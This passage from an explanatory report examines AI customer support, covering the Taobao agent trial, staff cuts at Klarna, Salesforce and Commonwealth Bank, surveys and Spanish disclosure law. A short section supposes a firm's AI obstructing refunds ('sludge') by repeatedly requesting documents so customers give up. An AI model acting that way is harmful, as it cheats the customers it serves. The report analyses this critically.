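The review *AI and jobs*, by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, suggests gains of this size are typical. Field experiments across several kinds of work mostly show productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent, which puts the software company at the lower end. The review warns that more than 70 percent of the experiments it covers, including those in laboratories, gave people simple, well-defined tasks.

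### An AI support agent on Taobao

Alibaba built an AI support agent for Taobao in May 2024 and tried it out that August. The agent followed the same written procedures as the support workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

A rule-based chatbot handled the easiest requests on the site before they could reach the AI. Alibaba sorted the remaining chats by how standard the problem was, not by how much a mistake would cost, and the AI could handle only the standard ones. Of the 680,676 chats in the study, only 39,432, or 5.8 percent, counted as suitable. A large share of these were about payments, although nearly half of all chats on the site concerned problems after a purchase.

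The trial involved 647 people who worked remotely and earned a fixed amount per chat plus a bonus for quality. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with the AI from August 15 to 31. These workers supervised the AI on the suitable chats, could take over at any time, and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The researchers compared each group's results with its own from the first two weeks of August, using much the same equation as above.

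Suitable chats became 15.5 percent shorter for the workers with the AI. (Wang and colleagues give 16.8 percent, which is the change in the logarithm of the length. The two measures differ more for larger changes, so all the percentages below are changes in the length itself.) The average customer rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, a large drop on a site where the average was 3.57.

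The effect on repeat contacts is less clear. Across the whole study, 43 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. For suitable chats, the AI raised this rate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they estimated a rise of 2.5 points, which was statistically significant. A small increase is therefore more likely than none.

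Repeat contacts are the trial's closest measure of errors. If the repeat-contact rate differed by two or three percentage points, Alibaba could calculate how much each error would have to cost to cancel out its labour savings.

The labour saving was probably small. The AI finished only 35 percent of its chats alone, and the chats it escalated lasted about 23 percent longer than similar chats handled entirely by a person. In the earlier invented example, where a worker's time costs $6 per request and the AI costs $1, the saving would be about 20 cents per request before counting errors. If each extra repeat contact takes another $6 of a worker's time, a 2.3-point rise in repeat contacts would reduce that saving by 14 cents. However, the AI handles the first part of each escalated chat, so the chat's length overstates the cost of escalation. If escalated chats took no more of a worker's time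 than other chats, the saving would be $1.10. Alibaba's actual wages and computing costs surely differed from the $6 and $1 used here.

### When a support worker takes over

Chats moved from the AI to a human worker in three ways. A monitoring program escalated a chat when the customer's request went beyond what the AI could do, for example when a customer who had asked about a payment then brought up a damaged parcel. A second program escalated chats in which the customer seemed frustrated or unsure whom they were talking to. The supervising worker could also step in before either program reacted.

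Because Wang and colleagues couldn't randomly decide which chats would escalate, they paired 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats from workers who didn't have the AI. In each pair, the customers had the same kind of problem and were about equally upset and urgent in their first message, and the workers had similar records. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from the chats they were paired with.

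| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Escalated because the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in on her own initiative | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Escalated because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

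When the AI passed a request it couldn't handle to a person, customers lost some time but got the same quality of service as if a person had answered from the beginning. Results were poor on every measure when a person took over from the AI with an upset customer.

Wang and colleagues think that takeovers prompted by customer frustration came too late. The monitoring program usually detected frustration only towards the end of a chat, after several failed exchanges, while the other two kinds of takeover happened much earlier. Workers who took over chats with upset customers also did a little less to help. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 when the AI had escalated for lack of ability. They took the initiative, for instance by explaining something unasked, in 44 percent of chats compared with 58 percent. They also asked fewer questions and offered less specific solutions,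 though they were just as sympathetic. The researchers compare this reduced effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe that nothing they do will help.

That may be so, but one fewer message does not show a large drop in effort, and a worker who joins a chat late has less left to say. The pay scheme could be a more mundane reason why workers put little effort into rescuing chats in general. Their pay for ordinary chats included a bonus for quality, but their pay for chats suitable for the AI depended only on the number of chats, so they had little to gain from winning back a customer whom the AI had annoyed.

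The comparison also exaggerates the damage. The paired chats began alike, but the last row includes only AI chats where the customer later became upset, while most of the chats they were paired with presumably went smoothly. A fair test would use chats where the customer became upset with a person, and those probably also ran long and earned poor ratings. The same problem favours the AI in the first row, which includes only chats where nothing went wrong enough for anyone to step in.

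The first row is therefore the most surprising, because even in the chats that went well for the AI, customers rated the service 0.86 points lower than they rated human agents. When each row is weighted by its share of the chats, these chats account for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings, and those with upset customers for less than a fifth. Better-timed takeovers would help the customers involved, but on these figures most of the fall would remain.

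Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated, since they came back no more often than customers helped by a person. This is plausible, but customers who gave up wouldn't have come back either, and they might well have left a rating of one. Only about one customer in six rated a chat. The share was similar for workers with and without the AI, which makes the comparison fairer, but we don't know what the customers who left no rating thought.

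### The chats the AI never touched

The workers with the AI also did better on the chats they handled alone. Those chats became 1.8 percent shorter, and their average rating rose by 0.09 points compared with the control group's. Workers switched to another chat less often during these chats and spent about six seconds less away from each. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervising the AI took less attention than answering its customers directly would have, and that workers gave the attention they saved to their other customers.

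Each gain is tiny, but these chats made up 94 percent of the total, so their combined benefit slightly outweighs the harm to the customers the AI served. Across all chats, length fell by about 3 percent, repeat contacts didn't change, and the average rating rose by 0.055 points, which could be due to chance. A company that looked only at the AI's own chats would have judged the system too harshly, given its effect on the whole operation. A vendor's resolution rate also leaves out what happens to the customers who reach a person.

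The AI finished only about 2 percent of all chats alone, so it is odd that the change in workload had any effect. The pay scheme may also have played a part, because good ratings on ordinary chats still earned a bonus and ratings on the AI's chats apparently did not. Workers who understood this had a reason to concentrate on ordinary chats. If they did, a firm that paid the same bonus for both kinds of chat would see a smaller gain on ordinary chats and perhaps better results when workers took over the AI's chats.

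### Phone calls and newer systems

*Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (2023), by a different Wang, with Huang, Hong and others, reports a natural field experiment, in which customers don't know they are being studied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, voice-based AI reduced complaints in some cases. When it failed to recognise what callers said, more of them asked for a person, and customers ended up worse off. The newer voice models that researchers tested in 2026 had the same weakness.

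The chat trials are also dated. The assistant at the software company used a model from 2020, the one at Alibaba dates from early 2024, and Alibaba's AI support agent is nearly as old. The best models of late 2026 can do far more. A better system would probably remove the drawbacks in speed and escalation, but its effect on ratings is less certain. In the Taobao trial, ratings fell sharply in the chats that the AI handled without trouble, so a system that finished twice as many chats in the same manner would have lowered the average further. Newer models may be more pleasant to deal with, but finding out whether customers now like them as much as people would require a trial that began after 2024.

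Seventeen days is also a short time. Over a longer period, customers may get used to an AI or tire of it, and workers change their habits. At the software company, the gains from the assistant lasted through the end of the data, and workers used Alibaba's assistant more and more over its four-week trial. Alibaba gave each system to all its workers the day after that system's trial ended, which left no comparison group for measuring later effects. Both Alibaba trials took place on a single Chinese shopping site, whose customers, procedures and practice of screening every request with a simpler chatbot may not resemble those of a bank or an airline elsewhere.

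These studies also did not measure whether the number of jobs changed. The trials fixed the number of workers in advance and measured how well they performed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have answered the same questions with 12 percent fewer hours of work, but had no data on whether it did.

### What is left for the workers

Support is tiring partly because customers take their anger out on the person who answers. At the software company, where workers regularly faced swearing and messages in capital letters, the assistant improved customers' tone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1. The average rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation, soon after a worker got the assistant. The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager, about 6 percent before, fell by roughly a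 quarter.

The assistant was also linked to fewer new workers quitting. About 25 percent of workers in their first six months would normally have left, and the rate was about 10 percentage points lower among those with the assistant. This result is the least certain, because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses for speed and problems solved made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay, and that the assistant had probably raised those bonuses. But they said that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many people reach them. Workers would then answer more customers for the same pay.

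Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, asked workers at the meal-delivery company to rate their mood at the end of each day. Those who only answered chats were happier once they had the assistant, particularly if they were new or had been struggling. Those who also answered phones and email, where the company offered no assistant, became unhappier on the days they worked on those channels. The researchers think these workers had seen how much easier the job could be and now resented doing it without the assistant. The assistant also made very good days rarer. In interviews, workers said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem, and the researchers suspect clicking on suggested replies made the work less rewarding.

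An AI support agent changes the work more than an AI assistant does, because it takes over some customers and leaves the rest to the worker. Suppose 10 of every 100 customers are angry, and the AI settles the requests of 50 calm ones. The worker then sees 50 customers, 10 of them angry, so the share of angry customers doubles from one in ten to one in five. If the AI also annoys five of the people it fails to help, the share rises to three in ten, and the worker's day is far more unpleasant even though only those five customers are treated worse than before.

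This effect was small in the Taobao trial because the AI took so few chats. A company that gave most of its requests to an AI would have to decide who deals with the customers the AI fails to help. Wang and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the first, some workers only supervise the AI and others only handle the remaining requests. The supervisors would probably notice problems sooner, but they would spend all day with customers who had already lost patience, and might eventually forget how to do the rest of the job. In the second, which Alibaba used, every worker does both. Workers keep their skills and get some ordinary conversations, but they are busy with other customers when the AI starts to go wrong.

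Good workers may also find that part of their job is now to teach the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues heard from a manager that some contact centres already ask their most skilled people to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. At the software company, the best workers taught the AI without being asked, because the supplier trained the model on their chats. The tool helped them little but helped their less experienced colleagues a great deal. The best workers also followed its suggestions more over time, although their own customers were slightly less satisfied as a result. If these workers stop working out their own answers, the supplier will have fewer good examples to train the next version on.

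## What happened at companies that replaced support staff with AI?

The field experiments did not show what happens when a firm shrinks its staff and relies on AI instead. For that we have to rely on company press releases, interviews and earnings calls. This evidence is weaker because it has no comparison group, and some of the companies sell AI or were about to sell shares.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-documented case because its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, talks about it so often. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI support agent it had launched a month earlier, built on OpenAI's technology, was doing as much work as 700 full-time support workers. The agent, which Klarna calls an AI assistant, had held 2.3 million conversations with customers, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna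 also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with people, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11, according to the press release reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The company expected the system to add $40 million to its profit, Fortune (2024) reported.

Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of how many people it would take to handle the AI's chats, not a count of lost jobs. Klarna laid off about 700 people in 2022, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* points out that the two figures are unrelated. The estimate isn't obviously inflated. With 2.3 million chats a month, each of the 700 people would handle about 150 per working day. At 11 minutes per chat, they would need to keep three or four chats open all day without a break.

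It is less clear what the AI did in those chats. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the bot recited Klarna's help pages accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "basically a filter to get to customer support". If Klarna counted chats like his among the two thirds, the AI was doing less of the work than that share suggests. The comparison of two minutes with 11 has a similar weakness, because an AI that passes on the difficult chats will look faster than the people who receive them.

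In December 2024, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had stopped hiring at the end of 2023 and that its headcount had since fallen by 22 percent to 3,500, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). To win over the remaining employees, he promised them a share of the savings in faster pay rises. He also had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results, to make the point that AI could replace every job, including his.

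In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising support and had led to "lower quality". Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a person. It began testing what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which support workers choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, for pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41, presumably an hour). He thought some of the workers might be Klarna customers.

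News stories described this as a reversal, and later accounts made it sound larger. *Will AI Take Your Job?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Siemiatkowski as admitting that Klarna hired back "a substantial number" of people. The new scheme had two workers when he announced the change. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and that it was "very much still AI-first". Klarna may have hired many more freelancers later, but two is the only number on record from that spring.

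That May, a Klarna spokesperson told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that the AI was still handling two thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82 percent and had cut repeat issues by 25 percent. These figures may have come from the AI's first month. The share and the repeat-issue figure match those in Klarna's February 2024 release, and the drop from 11 minutes to two reported there is 82 percent. If the figures were that old, Klarna had published no newer ones on quality in the fifteen months during which, by its chief executive's account, quality had suffered.

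In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that Klarna's AI was now doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million. In the quarter he was reporting on, though, Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations, up from $42 million a year earlier.

Those figures are compatible. Klarna had 114 million active users, 32 percent more than the year before, so its cost per user fell by 10 percent, from about 49 cents to 44 cents. But this drop doesn't measure the AI's contribution, because the AI was already answering most chats a year earlier and the $50 million pays for more than support. The output that Klarna credits to the AI grew by 22 percent, more slowly than the number of users, so the AI seems to be doing about the same share of a larger amount of work.

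By February 2026, Klarna said its AI was doing the work of 800 people, according to Fortune (2026), and its workforce had more than halved from over 7,000 in 2022. Siemiatkowski attributed the decline to "natural attrition" of about 20 percent a year. Attrition at that rate is enough to explain the decline without any layoffs, since a company that loses a fifth of its staff each year and replaces none will halve in about three years. In its first-quarter results, Klarna (2026) reported revenue per employee of nearly $1.4 million, four times the 2022 level.

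Most of the fall in Klarna's headcount since the start of 2022 came before its AI support agent started work in early 2024, so the agent can't account for all of it. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* says that aggressive adoption of AI led to a 50 percent fall over that period. But if 3,500 employees at the end of 2024 was 22 percent fewer than a year earlier, Klarna had about 4,500 at the end of 2023. By then it had already cut more than 2,500 of the roughly 3,500 jobs that it lost by the end of 2024.

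These totals also do not measure how many support workers lost their jobs, because Klarna has long bought much of its customer service from outside firms, whose staff do not appear in its headcount. Revenue per employee leaves out these workers too, and its rise also reflects Klarna's growth in lending.

"Reversal" is therefore only partly accurate. Klarna changed its mind about letting customers reach a person and about judging support by cost alone, but it kept using AI for the work it had already handed over and continued to shrink.

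### Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank and Sky

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made the largest cut that a chief executive has openly credited to AI. Marc Benioff said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive. He credited AI support agents that had handled "millions of conversations". Salesforce sells those agents to other firms as Agentforce, so Benioff was also promoting a company product.

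Salesforce's two headcounts are presumably real, but the number of conversations doesn't show how many problems the AI solved. The difference of 4,000 isn't a number of layoffs either, because Salesforce said in September 2025 that it no longer needed to replace support staff who left and had moved hundreds of others into sales and similar work. It gave no full breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 4,000 people lost their jobs.

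Salesforce executives later sounded less sure of the technology. In December 2025 Sanjna Parulekar, who works in product marketing at the company, told The Information that everyone there had been more confident about large language models a year before. By then Salesforce was adding more fixed rules to Agentforce, so that steps that must happen the same way every time no longer depended on the model. This doesn't show that the company wanted back the 4,000 support workers it had cut, although some headlines presented it that way.

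Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 call centre jobs within weeks. It told the workers in July 2025 that it no longer needed their jobs, having introduced an AI voice bot to answer incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision, and let the 45 workers choose between staying, moving to another job and leaving.

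Even the bank's own figure, a fall of 2,000 calls a week, supported cutting perhaps ten jobs, not 45. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work about 1,700 hours. To fill that time, each call would have had to take about 50 minutes, or more than half an hour if workers spent a third of their paid time on breaks, training and waiting. Few banking calls last that long. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing those 45 jobs, but it offered no other measurement.

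This was also the smallest of the cuts, and the only one where someone with access to the workplace could challenge the numbers. No union with members answering the phones disputed Klarna's or Salesforce's figures. Other cuts were quite possibly based on equally poor arithmetic.

Other firms have partly credited AI for changes that had several causes. Sky, the British broadcaster, cut 2,000 contact-centre jobs in 2025 "as part of an AI-led restructuring", according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*. When Sky announced the plan, it mainly cited customers' preference for dealing with simple things online, which they could do on a website without AI. Closing a call centre because customers use an app continues the kind of automation that began with phone menus.

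### A survey of support managers

The best-known cases are famous partly because they are extreme. Gartner surveyed a wider group in July and August 2026, asking 275 leaders of support departments what they had done. Targeted News Service carried Gartner's announcement of the latest results on November 5, 2026, and two Gartner analysts explained them in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026).

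| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Cut support workers because of AI | 21% |
| Froze hiring | 45% |
| Moved support workers to other parts of the company | 39% |
| Used forced reductions | 20% |
| Moved people to different roles within support | 71% |
| Rehired after an earlier cut | 7% |
| Plan to rehire within 18 months | 11% |
| Got the return they expected from AI | 4% |

Firms that had cut workers because of AI cut an average of 16.7 percent of their workforce over 18 months. If large and small firms cut at similar rates, that comes to about 3.5 percent of support workers across all the firms in the survey. The 16.7 percent figure is based on answers from only about 58 managers.

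A firm could make a cut of that size without layoffs. At the industry's estimated turnover of about 5 percent a month, it would shrink by 16.7 percent if it replaced nobody for three or four months. A complete freeze would remove 60 percent of its staff in 18 months, so the freezes that 45 percent of leaders report must be recent or partial, or these firms must have far lower turnover than estimated. Freezes are also easy to overlook because companies don't announce the jobs they leave unfilled.

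The share of firms that had cut support staff because of AI barely changed between October 2025 and August 2026, even though AI improved a great deal in those ten months. In October, 20 percent of 321 leaders told Gartner (2025) that they had done so, while 55 percent had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. By August the share making cuts was 21 percent, a rise well within the range of chance. Managers had planned more cuts than this. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31 percent had made or were planning layoffs in response to AI by the end of March 2027, and that 85 percent were widening the duties of their support workers. The August survey did not show that increase in layoffs, though some may still come.

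The figures on rehiring are hard to interpret. If every firm that rehired had cut workers because of AI, a third of the firms that made such cuts have already hired people back. But the analysts refer only to "previous reductions", which could include cuts made for other reasons. It is also unclear how many people came back. A firm that cut 50 workers and rehired two would count as rehiring, and Klarna would have counted in May 2025. Gartner predicts that half of the firms that cut support staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, and the new figures don't show whether this is right.

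Gibson (2026) reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* that only 4 percent of leaders, about 11 people, had got the return they expected from AI. The other 96 percent did not necessarily lose money. They would include a manager whose vendor promised a 50 percent saving and delivered 20 percent, so the low figure reflects expectations at least as much as it reflects AI. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Ivanova and covering all uses of AI, about one project in four had delivered the return it promised.

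Gartner sells advice to the kind of manager it surveys, so it benefits from finding that cutting staff is risky and that leaders need a careful plan, which is how its analysts present the results. The respondents also have an interest, since people who run support departments are unlikely to volunteer that their departments could do without people. These interests don't make the figures wrong. A head of support should know whether her own staff has shrunk, though she may not know whether AI was the reason.

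### Why firms cut too early

Kathy Ross, one of the two analysts, told Gibson that firms fall into a trap when they cut staff based on what they expect AI to do instead of what it has done. Her account doesn't explain why a firm that measures its workers' time in seconds would misjudge how much work it has.

Containment is often the wrong thing to measure. In the earlier example of 1,000 chats, the AI contained 750 and the other 250 went to staff, but 70 of the contained customers came back the next day with the same problem. A manager who treats containment as the resolution rate will keep enough staff for 250 requests and receive 320, which is 28 percent more. If the 80 customers who left without an answer also phone, the total rises to 400. Phone lines and chat windows often have different managers and reports, so the company may not connect the extra calls to the chatbot.

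Call centres that cut too many workers can easily fall behind, because the best-run ones already keep their staff busy almost all the time. A centre that plans for workers to be busy 92 percent of the time can take on only about 9 percent more work before requests arrive faster than people can answer them. The queue then grows until customers hang up, and many of them will call again. Keeping a few extra workers costs only their wages, so a sensible manager who isn't sure of her AI's resolution rate would keep too many rather than too few. Commonwealth Bank kept too few, and the union described overtime and team leaders answering phones.

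The requests that remain also take longer. Suppose 67 of every 100 requests are easy and take a worker five minutes each, while the other 33 take 15 minutes each. If the AI handles all the easy ones perfectly, it takes over two thirds of the requests but only about 40 percent of the work. A firm that cut two thirds of its staff would have little more than half the people it needed. Klarna's figure of two thirds is a share of chats, not of working time, and the same is true of most vendors' resolution rates. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that simple inquiries will become fully automated and people will handle the nuanced ones. A worker may therefore close fewer requests an hour than last year because the requests are harder, without working any more slowly.

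Leggett says Klarna laid off people with institutional knowledge as it tried to automate as much as it could, though Siemiatkowski says most departures were voluntary. Either way, the firm loses people who know which written procedures are out of date and could have noticed the AI following them.

Hiring replacements uses up much of what a firm saves by cutting staff. An American firm that lets 100 support workers go and hires 100 new ones six months later saves about $2.3 million at the mean salary. If recruiting and training cost $10,000 to $20,000 per person, the industry's estimate of what each departure costs, the firm then spends $1 million to $2 million, not counting severance pay or lost customers. The new workers also need time to get good at the job. An AI assistant shortens that time, as it did at the software company, so a firm that buys a good one can recover from a premature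 cut at lower cost. This may make the mistake less damaging in future, but it is no reason to expect fewer firms to make it.

A firm may also attribute layoffs to AI when it made them for other reasons. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to shrink. Communications of the ACM cites this overlap as a reason it is hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. Gartner (2026) likewise attributed most of the recent cuts in support to the wider economy, not to automation alone. Klarna's 2022 layoffs came during the post-pandemic cuts.

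An executive looks better saying that AI does the work of 700 people than admitting that the company hired too many people in 2021, especially when investors are listening. Leggett noted that Klarna committed most heavily to AI while it was preparing to sell shares, and wondered how much of the reported saving was for show. Misleading claims also do harm because other managers set their own targets by them. In the IBM survey, 64 percent of chief executives said the risk of falling behind had led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

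None of these retreats followed an expensive mistake. Siemiatkowski cited lower quality and Commonwealth Bank cited a faulty assessment, but neither mentioned a lawsuit, a fine or a large wrong payment. Customer support was supposed to be easy to automate because its errors cost little, and so far these cases don't contradict that premise. The firms instead misjudged the resolution rate, another term in the break-even formula, and the time that the leftover requests would take. Low error costs may even have encouraged these misjudgments, because a firm that pays little for each bad answer gets no early warning that its AI is solving fewer problems than the dashboard suggests.

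## What does automated support mean for customers?

A firm can overestimate its AI for months because its customers bear most of the failures. They also gain from automation, mainly by saving time. Someone who would have spent half an hour on hold gets a reply at once, even at night or on a public holiday. Customers can also write in Polish or Hindi to a firm with no staff who speak either language, though AI phone support still works much worse in some languages, such as Korean, than in English.

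Automated support should also make answers more consistent. Customers often have to phone repeatedly and get varying or even contradictory information, according to Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025). Using one AI with one set of rules should help, but *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found that AI still doesn't treat customers quite alike. In the study, AI models rewrote complaints about banks and lenders from a public US database in 36 styles, to sound like people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

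Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. That is a lot, given that only about 9 percent of complaints in one of the tests led to any money. Complaints written in the styles of older, better-educated and better-off people did slightly better on average, but no gap between groups exceeded half a percentage point. Although the systems hardly discriminated between groups, a customer's refund could still depend on how she phrased her complaint. Support workers may be even less consistent, but Priest didn't give them the same test.

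### What customers lose

Suppose a widow wants to close her late husband's phone account. The AI asks for a code it sent to his phone, which she can't unlock. She explains this, and it offers to send the code again. A support worker would see in a few seconds that the procedure can't work. An AI might see it too, but the firm may not have given it a rule for this case or permission to skip the check. If the chat can't transfer her to a person, she has to keep repeating these steps until she gives up.

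Such dead ends seem to be common when AI service goes wrong. Ada, a company that sells AI support agents, reports that 74 percent of consumers who described bad experiences said the AI had not understood their question, and 56 percent said they had reached a dead end. The low ratings from upset customers in the Taobao trial suggest that it may be too late by then to pass an angry customer to a person.

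Automated support is worst for people with rare problems, because the AI has the fewest examples and rules for their cases. It can also fail people in distress, who may not explain clearly what is wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, warned that rigid automated sorting can filter out people whose vulnerability is complex or unusual. The service wants firms to show that their systems identify and help these customers.

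Legislators worry most about older people. The Spanish law's preamble cites statistics showing weaker digital skills among people who are older, poorer or living in small towns. Metrigy, a research firm, found that people aged 45 and over were the most reluctant to deal with AI. But in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*, Ballard reports that the preference for dealing with a person is growing fastest among those aged 18 to 34, who presumably know how to use a chatbot.

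### What customers tell surveys

Hardly any of the surveys on this subject are independent, because most of the companies that run them sell something to support departments. AnswerConnect, which published *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think*, employs people to answer other firms' phones. Pegasystems, which sells automation software, paid for the poll described in Customer Experience Dive's *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service*. Qualtrics, which published *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), sells software for measuring customers' opinions. Gartner (2026) sells advice to support managers.

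| Survey | People asked | Who paid | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, early 2026 | 3,566 consumers and business customers | Gartner | 50% find service easier when firms use generative AI; 87% call access to a person essential |
| Qualtrics, 2025 | 20,000 in 14 countries | Qualtrics | Nearly one in five users of AI service saw no benefit |
| Customer Experience Dive, on a YouGov poll | Over 4,700 in North America and the UK | Pegasystems | 46% say AI service rarely or never succeeds |
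| AnswerConnect, April 2026 | 6,000 in the US, UK and Canada | AnswerConnect | 85% prefer a person; 31% would hang up on an AI |

The sponsors' interests don't explain the whole pattern. AnswerConnect profits when customers prefer people, but Pegasystems does not, and its poll also reflected poorly on AI. Verint, which published Ballard's article, sells automation, yet it found that 61 percent of customers prefer a person.

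Qualtrics' "four times" compares AI service with AI use in general. People who open ChatGPT have usually chosen to and stop if it doesn't help, while people who meet a support chatbot often had no alternative, so some of the difference would remain even if both systems were equally good. A more worrying finding from Qualtrics' research, reported in Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty*, is that only 35 percent of people worldwide say AI support solves their problem. That is far below the 67 percent that Intercom reports for Fin, though the first figure measures people's general impressions and the second counts conversations, including some in which the customer gave up.

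### Why people choose what they say they dislike

Survey questions about people and AI rarely mention waiting time. Suppose a conversation takes five minutes with either, and the AI solves 60 percent of problems. Customers whose problems it doesn't solve then have to join the queue for a person. If the wait is 20 minutes, going straight to a person takes 25 minutes, while trying the AI first takes 15 on average. Trying the AI first is faster whenever the wait is longer than about three minutes and 20 seconds. A customer could therefore tell a pollster truthfully that she prefers people and still choose the AI when the line is busy.

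Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Metrigy found that 84.9 percent of consumers prefer a person, and 80.1 percent still do if a person or an automated service could solve the problem. Ballard reports that 69 percent of those who prefer a person would switch to an automated service that could fully resolve their issue, which would leave about 19 percent of all customers unwilling to switch. Both results can be true, because people often use things they would not choose in ideal conditions.

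What customers do is better evidence of their preferences than what they say, but their choices also depend on how long the firm makes them wait for a person. If a firm cuts staff until the wait is 40 minutes, more customers will use the AI, and a manager may mistake this for a preference. According to Gartner (2026), only 27 percent of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience, so a firm that gives its AI too much to handle may drive away customers the AI could have helped later.

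### When does good service pay?

Automation lets companies offer some support that was previously too expensive. A shop that earns $4 on an order can't spend $6 of a support worker's time explaining how to assemble the product. It can spend $1 on an AI, so customers who used to get a page of frequently asked questions may now get help with their specific problem.

The same technology can also make money by being unhelpful. Suppose a firm owes 1,000 customers $40 each. If its AI asks for the same documents three times and 30 percent of the customers give up, the firm keeps $12,000. Economists call this kind of obstruction "sludge". It predates AI, but an AI can do it without a support worker who feels sorry for the caller. Even without bad intent, a firm that rewards its managers for containment will drift towards it, which is why Gartner warns against "containment traps". Small (2026) writes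 in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* that a chatbot will put savings first if the company does.

The main restraint on firms is that customers can leave. Home of Direct Commerce reports that 44 percent of bad experiences led customers to cut their spending. If that held for the 300 who gave up, 132 would buy less, and the firm would lose overall if each had brought in more than about $91 of profit. A supermarket would probably lose from such a policy, but a landlord holding a deposit or an airline whose passenger flies once in ten years might gain. The firm may never learn why its sales fell, because 31 percent of British consumers tell the company nothing after a bad experience.

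Once AI answers most questions, a firm can also charge customers to talk to a person, include this in a premium plan or send its biggest spenders to the front of the queue. This could pay for support workers whom the firm would otherwise dismiss, and Klarna's renewed promise of a person on request suggests that some firms see human service as a selling point. But a firm that charges customers to bypass its AI earns more when the AI is worse. The customers who most need a person, such as the widow locked out of the account, also may not be able to pay.

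### Laws on disclosure and access to a person

Spain has done the most to counter this. Under its new law, a firm can't use automatic answering as its only form of customer service, and a chatbot or phone menu has to let the customer ask for a person at any point. The firm must answer 95 percent of those requests "on average" within three minutes, and this odd mix of a percentage and an average may cause disputes. In the example above, trying the AI first is quicker only when the wait for a person is longer than about three minutes, so enforcing the law would give Spanish customers a real choice.

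The law also forbids firms from earning extra income from customer service at customers' expense, which seems to rule out a fee for reaching a person. People aged 65 or over and people with disabilities get priority on the phone. Firms must give a written receipt for a complaint on request, which helps customers who later need evidence, as a screenshot helped Moffatt. An outside auditor must check each firm's quality figures every year.

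These rules cover providers of basic services such as energy, water and transport, whatever their size, and other large companies that sell to consumers. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, but firms have until December 28, 2026 to comply (KPMG, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of its effect on waiting times or staffing.

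A firm can comply and still save money. In the earlier invented example, an AI that resolved 50 percent of requests saved $140 per 100 requests before the cost of errors. If 40 of the 100 customers choose a person from the menu and the AI still resolves half of the other 60 requests, the firm saves $84. The 40 cost the firm no more than they did before it had the AI, whereas customers the AI has to escalate cost more.

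The European Union's AI Act requires much less. Article 50, which applies from August 2, 2026, requires companies that build chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It doesn't give customers a right to speak to a person. The disclosure would have helped the Cursor customers who objected to "Sam", but not someone who already knows she is talking to a machine and can't reach a person.

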